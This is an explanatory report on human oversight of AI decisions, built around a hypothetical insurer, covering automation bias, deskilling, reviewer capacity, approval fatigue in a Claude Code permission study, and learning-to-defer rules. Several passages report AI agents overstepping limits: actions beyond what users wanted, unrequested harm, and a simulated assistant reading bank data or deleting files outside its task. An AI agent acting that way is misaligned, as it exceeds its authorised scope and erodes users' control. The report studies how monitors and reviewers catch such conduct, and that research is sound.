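Some failures are nearly impossible for any one reviewer to notice. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and couldn't judge its overall accuracy. If the error rate of the insurer's AI rose from 2% to 4%, a reviewer who read 100 files a day would have four errors to find instead of two. She would be unlikely to notice the change, even if she caught every error. Someone who tracks successful appeals across all claims has a much better chance of noticing it.

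### When the AI discriminates

A single biased decision can look reasonable, because the bias is in the pattern across decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied whether professionals would correct such a pattern. This is the Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cited on employees' loyalty to their companies. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. For each pair, the participant chose one applicant.

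The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals chose without an AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

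The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. This was far from following the AI blindly, since choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched its advice about half the time. But knowing about the bias did not make people any more likely to resist it.

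The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and professionals overrode the fair AI's advice to suit such preferences. Human review can therefore put back discrimination that engineers have removed.

The sums of money were small, and an actual employer would face legal and reputational risks that the participants did not. The generic AI also predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (roughly 91% against 85%), so following it could pay slightly more. But a University of Washington study, reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, gives the main finding some support. In that study, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 kinds of job, and their choices reflected the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when that bias was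 moderate.

If the insurer's AI refused too many claims from one district, the claims handlers would see a series of refusals, each with a plausible reason. Comparing refusal rates between districts would probably achieve more than asking the handlers to watch for discrimination.

### Losing the skill to check

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983), the more an automated system can do, the more its human operator's skill and awareness of what is happening decline over time. The operator then has to step in mainly when something unusual goes wrong, and is badly prepared to do so.

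At the insurer, a handler who settles thirty water claims a week learns to recognize a pipe joint that failed overnight. After two years of approving the AI's proposals, she may have forgotten some of this, and a handler hired after the AI arrived may never learn it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, call the second problem "never-skilling" and consider it a particular risk for junior doctors.

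The best-known direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly. At four centres in Poland, doctors began to use an AI that points out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. In total, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

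The study can't establish that the AI caused the six-point drop in three months, though such a drop would be alarming if it did. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. Even if the AI caused the drop, doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, and inattention might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

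A doctor who is there to check the AI needs her own judgement to recognise its mistakes, so her unaided skill matters even if the AI is always switched on. That skill may matter little when the AI is always on and is there to help her.

### Where people do better with an AI

Large trials have found that AI can make experts better at their work. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their workload was 44% lower. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they had an AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

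These results are strong, but they compare people who have an AI with people who don't. The insurer already has an AI that can decide claims, and wants to know whether adding a person improves its decisions. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should outperform the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. An arrangement can meet the second standard without meeting the first.

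*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from using it.

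A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern across many experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the condition for useful review, since a more accurate AI leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

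Newer work with language models is a little more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians have training in AI or when the workflow is built for collaboration.

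Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains much of the difference between tasks. A radiologist can check a spot the AI has marked on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it seems plausible. In the insurer's case, a proposal that cites the plumber's note and shows the relevant sentence is easier to check than a confident summary, though this won't help when the AI has overlooked the note.

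### Judging first, explanations and training

One possible remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this in their list of ways to support human overseers, partly because it leaves a record of each reviewer's independent judgment. Schlicker and colleagues tested it on half of their participants, who first classified each heart sound on their own and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

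Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does count against the idea that forming an opinion first is enough to protect it from the AI's influence. Participants' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but they then gave up too many of the correct ones.

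An organisation might therefore get more from these first judgements if a second handler, rather than the first, settled any disagreement with the AI. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The AI would also save no time, because a handler would still decide every claim from scratch. However, they suggest that judging first may help people keep their skills, which could justify using the arrangement on some of the files.

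Liu and colleagues report that explaining an AI's output to people does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. One difficulty is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the AI has answered. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender and nationality, contributed to an applicant's grade, and still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Everyone with an AI saw such explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done worse without them.

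Dratsch, the radiologist who led the mammography study, has suggested showing users how confident the AI is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these. A confidence figure could help if the AI were less confident when it was wrong. In the case of the ruined floor, it would make matters worse if the AI were 95% confident that the leak was slow.

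Training in the use of AI is not enough by itself, since the physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course and still followed flawed advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Training in the subject itself looks more promising, given how well the advanced radiology residents resisted misleading estimates. But those residents also had more years of practice, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and experience.

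### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues also propose measures that don't rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Employers can enforce breaks, split long reviews among several people, and rotate staff between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They can also have experts regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that someone in the organisation still knows how to do it.

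*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. It takes most of these measures from earlier research on automation and human attention and argues for applying them to AI agents, but it doesn't report a trial of them. The two measures it proposes itself are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and to check whether the AI's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. The colonoscopy study strengthens the case for unaided practice because it suggests that there may be a loss to prevent, but it didn't test whether practice prevents it.

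Unaided practice could also help the insurer measure errors. Suppose each handler decides one file in twenty without seeing the AI's proposal, and a senior colleague later establishes the right answer for a sample of these. The insurer would then know how often handlers working alone are wrong, how often the AI is wrong on the same files, and whether either rate is changing. Without this comparison, it can't tell whether a handler who rarely disagrees with the AI is deferring to it or independently reaching the same conclusions.

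Reviewers may not welcome these measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance on AI. Managers may also dislike them, since breaks and unaided files both reduce the number of claims a handler closes in a day.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The insurer can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from her ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors she missed. It can measure the rate by planting errors for her to find. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

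The insurer would take files whose right answer it has already established, attach a wrong AI proposal to each, and mix them into the reviewer's queue. If she catches 30 out of 50, her estimated catch rate is 60%. But 50 files is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from about 46% to 72%, so the insurer can't be sure that she catches even half of the errors. If she caught 120 out of 200, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

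The planted errors have to resemble the AI's own. A refusal that gives fire as the cause of a flooded kitchen would be easy to catch and would make the reviewer look better than she is. The insurer could base its planted files on past appeals, such as the one about the kitchen floor. It also has to limit the number of planted files, because a reviewer will probably read more carefully if every tenth file contains an error than if every fiftieth does. Her score would then overstate how well she does on an ordinary day.

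The insurer's system must stop any planted refusal before a letter goes out, even if the reviewer approves it. Engineers must also remove the planted files from the data before they retrain the AI, or it will learn from mistakes that the insurer invented.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted errors has a reason to object to anything that looks slightly odd. Objecting more often would raise her catch rate, but could also raise her false override rate and leave claimants with more errors than before.

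So the insurer needs to measure both rates, and the false override rate is harder to measure precisely. The insurer could estimate it by adding files on which the AI's proposal is known to be right to the reviewer's work and counting how many she changes. If she changes 1 of 50, the estimate is 2%, but the interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% removes more errors than she adds only if her false override rate is below about 1.2%, and 50 files are too few to tell whether it is. If she changed 20 of 1,000, the interval would be about 1.3% to 3.1%, just enough to conclude that she adds more errors than she removes.

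## Why does expert review fail to keep up with AI output?

Even a reviewer who removes more errors than she adds can read only a limited number of files in a day. How much AI output experts can check depends on the number of decisions, the time each takes to check, and whether an expert can judge the output at all. The last factor seldom limits the review of insurance claims, because a handler with the whole file and enough time can usually work out whether the policy covers a ruined floor.

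In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They focus on AI companies, where AI now writes most new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam also thinks researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models, so the volume of output may eventually make it harder to judge.

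### How many reviewers 10,000 claims need

Suppose the insurer wants a person to check all 10,000 daily claims, and a careful check takes 6 minutes. That is 1,000 hours of review a day. If a full-time reviewer has 7 productive hours a day after breaks and meetings, the insurer needs 143 reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness.

Those reviewers would be looking for 200 errors. If they caught 60%, they would correct 120, so each correction would take more than eight hours of work, even before counting the correct decisions they wrongly changed.

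A few difficult claims can add a lot of review time. If one claim in ten took 30 minutes instead of 6, the insurer would need 1,400 hours of review a day, or 200 reviewers. If the number of claims doubled, the AI could probably handle the increase with more computing power, but the insurer would have to find and train enough people to double its number of reviewers.

Shortening the checks would be much easier. At 2 minutes per claim, 48 reviewers would be enough, and the insurer could still say that a person had approved every decision. But reviewers might only have time to read the AI's summary, which left out the plumber's note in the case of the ruined floor.

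### Why claims wait before reviewers are fully busy

Having just enough reviewers for the average day still leaves claimants waiting, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A simple model of a queue gives the average time that a claim spends with a reviewer:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of claims she can handle per hour, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and W is the average number of hours from a claim's arrival to her decision. A reviewer who needs 6 minutes per claim can handle 10 an hour.

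| Claims arriving per hour | Share of her time spent working | Average time to a decision | Average number of claims on her desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

When claims rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, her work increases by less than a fifth, but claims take four times as long. This happens because she can't save up quiet minutes for a later rush, and the busier she is, the fewer gaps she has to clear a backlog. If 10 or more claims arrive every hour, the backlog keeps growing and the formula no longer applies.

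In the model, a single reviewer checks claims in the order they arrive, and nobody withdraws a claim while it waits. Claims arrive independently at random, at a steady average rate. The time she takes per claim follows an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. Her average pace never changes, and the queue has settled into its long-run pattern.

Some of these assumptions overstate the insurer's problem. If 150 reviewers shared one queue, each claim would go to whoever was free first. The multi-reviewer version of the model then gives an average wait of less than a minute before a check begins, even though each reviewer is busy 95% of the time. The insurer would lose some of this benefit if it kept separate queues for water damage, theft and storms. A shared queue also would not reduce the 1,000 hours of work. Other assumptions understate the problem, since one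 storm can bring in thousands of claims at once.

The assumption that reviewers work at a constant pace is probably the least realistic. A reviewer with 19 files waiting is likely to hurry, which shortens the queue but may also lower her catch rate. Her manager will see the shorter queue but not the missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same.

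### What one company did with three times as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose reviewers could not keep up with AI output. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

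The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing developers with themselves before and after they began using AI, He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. Developers chose when and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which probably made each one slower to check.

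Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
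| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems. But reviewers had twice as much to read and commented on no more pull requests than before.

Changes also began to queue. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least about 66 hours from the first piece of work to the merge. That figure later fell, mainly because more changes bypassed human reviewers. For changes that a human reviewer commented on, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

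AI-written code does not always wait longer than human code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents studied were merged faster on average than those from people, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Limited review seems to be more widespread than delays. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code fell as output grew in leading open-source AI projects.

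Thinner review did not produce an obvious rise in faults at the company. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. The number of reverts per developer rose, but the number of pull requests rose faster. He and colleagues take the lower share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't conclude that the code was as good as before, and the revert rate couldn't show that, because developers revert only the faults they notice. A security weakness or tangled code that makes later work harder can go unnoticed for years. The merge rate is an even weaker sign of quality, since lenient reviewers approve more changes.

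The insurer would have the same difficulty if it halved its checking time and the share of claimants who appealed did not change, because many of its mistakes never lead to an appeal.

The company had no cap on its spending on AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them, so He and colleagues regard its gains in output as an upper bound. Other companies may see a smaller increase in code, but they may also have fewer reviewers available.

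### Approval fatigue and the Claude Code study

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions in a day and may stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

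To test whether people notice dangerous commands in permission requests, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which uses an AI model to examine actions before they happen, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

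Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests, so shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show each tester a dangerous command, so the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

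In this experiment, adding a person who clicked through requests made almost no difference. The testers caught only 6 commands that the automated check missed. The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and the check and the testers together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in interrupting its users less. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no code or data to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which is little evidence of how any individual would perform over time.

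The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the automated check wrongly blocked safe commands. A check that blocked every command would be useless, even though it would catch all the dangerous ones.

An earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. The automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from employees' ordinary use. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check, so the version that caught 89% may have a different rate of false alarms.

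Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also didn't randomly assign users to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

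On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. For most actions, users now monitor the agent and can step in, rather than approving each action beforehand.

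### Larger requests and fewer of them

Claude Code users reject only 3% of the agent's requests to take a single action but 39% of its plans. This suggests that people engage more when they can see what the agent is trying to do. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the higher rate does not show that they are good at spotting danger. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

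*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that requests for single actions often leave out what a person needs to judge them. A request to pay a plumber's €900 invoice looks fine unless the reviewer can see that the insurer paid the same invoice last week. A command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31.

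Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. The insurer could show a reviewer 50 water-damage refusals side by side, each with the evidence for what caused the damage, and she might notice that the AI had classified every leak as slow. But if 2% of the refusals were wrong, about 64% of such batches would contain at least one mistake. She would need to be able to reject individual refusals, because approving all 50 at once would often mean approving a mistake.

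Bodkin and colleagues propose checking still larger units of work. Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a model's training and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Auditing only a sample reduces the amount of checking, but nobody has yet shown that such audits catch errors.

If reviewers' attention is limited, asking for their approval less often should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all with one who gets three hundred and approves a malicious action near the end. The stricter system, which sends more requests, has the worse result. This conclusion comes from modelling rather than from observing reviewers.

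In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

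In a second group, a model allowed eight of the required actions automatically, so people received only 10 requests, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, so fewer requests did not make them more vigilant. A third group wrote rules in advance, received about 11 requests on average, and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and they usually said yes when it did.

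Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting three hundred requests to five. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Still, the results suggest that an organisation can't assume people will review requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them.

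### When manual approval is still worth having

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly wants agents in general to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. An automated check that misses one dangerous command in nine may be good enough when the worst outcome is a lost draft, but not when the command could delete a customer database that has no backup.

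Whether people are careful enough in these cases is less certain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence. In Yan's experiment, about a third of those who approved every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, although the task didn't call for it.

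Manual approval of high-stakes actions therefore makes most sense when requests are rare and look different from routine ones, and when the person has the evidence and time to check them. Salerno and colleagues also recommend stating clearly whether an action can be undone. Anthropic's study did not test approval under these conditions, so its 13.6% is not a fair estimate of how well such approval would work, but there is not yet good evidence that it would work well.

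The insurer could afford to reserve human approval for the 100 most consequential claims a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 50 hours to review, which would require 8 reviewers instead of 143. Each reviewer could read the whole file and give reasons for her decision. But if the insurer chose those claims by value alone, the €3,000 claim for the kitchen floor would probably not be among them.

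## Which decisions should be sent to a human?

An insurer that can carefully review only a few claims needs a better way to choose them than by their value. If it chose at random, its reviewers would spend nearly all their time on decisions that were already right. Deferral means passing a case to a human instead of letting the AI decide it. In 1970, C. K. Chow published one of the first analyses of when a machine should decline to answer.

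### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, the AI should defer a case to a human when its probability of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the average harm of a wrong decision. Suppose a review costs €15 and a wrong decision does €300 of harm on average. The threshold is then 5%. If the AI has a 12% chance of being wrong about a claim, the expected harm of letting it decide is €36, so it should defer. At a 3% chance, the expected harm is €9, which is less than the cost of a review, so the AI should decide the claim itself.

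*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, in which the AI defers when the expected loss from its decision is at least the cost of review. This allows some errors to count as worse than others. The cost of review can also vary by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This would suit an insurer that takes 30 minutes to check a fire claim and six minutes to check a theft claim.

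The AI only needs to determine whether its chance of error is above the threshold, not exactly what that chance is. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a review cost of 0.2. The AI should decide for itself whenever one answer has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule fails when the AI's confidence is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated AI is correct on 97% of the claims for which it reports 97% confidence. If it is correct on only 88% of them, the rule still leaves them all to the AI, although the actual chance of error, 12%, is more than twice the cost of a review. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. One remedy is to set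 separate thresholds for different classes, an approach that *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) attributes to Fumera and colleagues. The insurer could have one threshold for refusals and another for payments.

Language models can be confident and wrong. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) asked small language models each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. This measure was a useful guide to accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Larger models may be better calibrated, but an insurer would have to check this on its own claims.

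Chow's rule also doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose that when photographs of storm-damaged roofs are badly blurred, the AI gets 40% of the claims wrong and the reviewer gets 38% wrong. Chow's rule would send all of these claims for review, even though each review would prevent only 0.02 errors on average and cost as much as 0.05 errors.

### Comparing the AI with the reviewer

Learning to defer takes account of the reviewer's mistakes as well as the AI's. Let L_AI(x) be the expected loss if the AI decides case x, and L_human(x) the expected loss if the reviewer decides it. The AI should defer when:

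L_AI(x) − L_human(x) > threshold

If reviewers have time for every case that deserves review, the threshold is the cost of a review. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for any number of experts, which sends each case to whichever expert has the lowest sum of expected loss and consultation fee. When there is one reviewer and consulting the AI costs almost nothing, this rule is the same as the inequality above.

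With a threshold of 0.05 errors, the two rules treat these hypothetical claims as follows:

| Claim | AI's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Errors removed by a review | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage with blurred photographs | 40% | 38% | 0.02 | Review | AI decides |
| Water damage with a plumber's note | 12% | 3% | 0.09 | Review | Review |
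| Stolen phone with a receipt | 1% | 1% | 0 | AI decides | AI decides |

The insurer has to use the reviewer's chance of error when she can see the AI's proposal, as she does at work. She catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions, so her break-even point is about 3.2%. This also applies to single claims, so reviewing a claim where the AI's chance of error is lower than that would do harm even if the review were free. Her rates would probably differ between easy and difficult claims, and the insurer would need to estimate them separately.

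Montreuil and colleagues also let the system choose what information to buy for the expert. An expert who would otherwise be a poor choice can become the best one if a document reduces her expected loss by enough to cover its price. For example, the insurer might request a plumber's report before a handler reviews a water claim, but not before she reviews a claim for a stolen phone.

### What 500 reviews a day can achieve

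When reviewers are scarce, their capacity sets the threshold. Suppose the insurer can review 500 of its 10,000 daily claims. It ranks the claims by L_AI(x) − L_human(x), sends the top 500 to reviewers and lets the AI decide the rest. The threshold is then the difference for the 500th claim.

This threshold is about the number of errors that one more review would prevent. If it is 0.06 and an error does €300 of harm, another review is worth €18, so the insurer should hire more reviewers if a review costs €15. If the threshold were 0.03, the review would be worth only €9, and the insurer would have too many reviewers. After a storm, there are more doubtful claims for the same 500 reviews, so the threshold rises. If fewer than 500 claims would benefit from review on a quiet day, reviewers should check only those.

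A good ranking makes a large difference. A random 500 claims contain about 10 of the day's 200 errors. If a ranking places half of the errors in its top 500, those claims contain 100. With the same catch rate of 60% and false override rate of 2%, the results are:

| | Random 500 | Top-ranked 500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors among the reviewed claims | 10 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 6 | 60 |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | about 10 | 8 |
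| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | about 204 | 148 |

Random review makes the insurer's decisions slightly worse, while ranked review removes about a quarter of the errors. At six minutes per claim, both take 50 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would correct 120 errors in 1,000 hours, so ranked review makes half as many corrections in a twentieth of the time. But it only does this well if the claims the AI rates as least certain include half of the errors, which the insurer can't assume.

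So far, the ranking treats every error as equally harmful. To give priority to severe harm, the insurer can multiply the chance that a review corrects an error by the harm the error would do. Suppose reviewers are equally good at all claims, so that only the AI's chance of error and the amount at stake affect the ranking. A €200 phone claim with a 30% chance of error has an expected harm of €60, a €40,000 fire claim with a 0.5% chance has €200, and a €3,000 kitchen claim with a 12% chance has €360. The kitchen claim ranks first by expected harm, even though the AI is most likely to err on the phone claim and the fire claim has the highest value.

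The insurer may correct fewer errors this way but prevent more harm. Suppose the top 500 claims by expected harm contain 60 errors that average €4,000, while the top 500 by likely error contain 100 that average €500. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would correct 36 instead of 60, but they would prevent €144,000 of harm instead of €30,000.

The amount of money lost doesn't fully measure harm, since wrongly refusing a €3,000 claim can leave a family without a kitchen, whereas the insurer would barely notice paying the same amount by mistake. Someone at the insurer has to decide how much more a wrongful refusal should count.

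### Dividing fraud cases among analysts

Real teams have several reviewers with different strengths and limited hours. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF to assign cases to such a team, and tested it on applications to open bank accounts. A separate alert model flags suspicious applications, and DeCCaF decides who should handle each one:

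1. A classifier estimates the probability that the application is fraudulent, which also gives the chance that an automatic decision would be right.
2. A second model estimates each analyst's chance of being right about the application. It learns from past decisions by the whole team and needs only one analyst's decision per case.
3. In training, both models give more weight to cases where a mistake costs more. In the main scenarios, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant.
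4. A solver takes a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, and the number of cases each analyst can handle. It then looks for the assignment with the best expected result for the whole batch.

The solver assigns the whole batch together because the best analyst for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one claim. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about a theft and a 90% chance about a fire. Ben has a 90% chance on the theft and a 60% chance on the fire. If the system assigns the theft first, it picks Ana, who is better at it, and Ben gets the fire, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the theft and Ana the fire raises this to 1.8.

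Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They compared it with another method that sends each case to the analyst most likely to be right, or to the next best if that analyst has no time left. DeCCaF did significantly better in five of six scenarios, which varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. In the sixth, which had the fewest alerts and the lowest relative cost for false alarms, it did no better than the other method or random assignment.

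All nine analysts were simulated. To create their decisions, the researchers took the right answer for each application and changed it with a probability that depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. The applications were also synthetic, though based on real ones. The experiment shows that DeCCaF can exploit differences between analysts when those differences follow patterns like these, but not that real analysts differ in this way. Simulated analysts also don't get tired or change how they work when they receive only difficult cases.

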